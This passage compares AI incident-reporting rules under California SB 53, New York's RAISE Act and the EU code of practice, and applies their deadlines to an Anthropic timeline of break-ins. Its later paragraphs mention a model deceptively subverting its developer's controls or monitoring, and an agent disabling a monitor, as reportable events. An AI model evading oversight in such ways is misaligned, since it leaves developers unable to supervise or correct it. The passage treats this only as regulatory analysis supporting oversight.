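California's form has only four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, lists the same four items for New York. Both states allow developers to amend a report when they learn more, but don't require it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers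 in either state have only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's new AI office may issue rules requiring further information after an incident.

Developers of general-purpose AI models who sign the EU's voluntary code agree to give the chain of events in their first incident report and a root cause analysis in their last. They have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Until the incident is resolved, they must send an update at least every four weeks. The root cause analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards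 that failed. Investigators could provide all of this by reading transcripts and rerunning the model, without examining its activations.

Anthropic's timeline shows how little a developer may understand when a first report is due. It identified the first three break-ins on July 24. A 72-hour deadline counted from then would have fallen on July 27, the day it notified its evaluation partner and the affected organizations. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 8, when its published explanation was still that the incidents were mainly an operational failure. The fuller diagnosis came on day 47. A report to either state would have contained the earlier explanation, if any, and Anthropic could have chosen whether to correct it. METR's investigation, with an initial term of eight weeks, would also have missed both deadlines.

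The break-ins probably wouldn't have counted as critical safety incidents in either state anyway. The definitions cover certain deaths and injuries, as well as catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic reports nothing on that scale.

California's definition of an incident also covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York has a similar provision. If an agent disables a monitor without hurting anyone, the developer may therefore need to know whether the agent was deceptive or confused before it can decide whether it has to report the event. Model forensics tries to establish this. A developer in California might say it hasn't discovered an incident until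 investigators have an answer. New York leaves less room for delay, because its 72-hour deadline starts running once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

All these deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can fail to notice one for months without missing a deadline. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the media and research papers, and to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report them.
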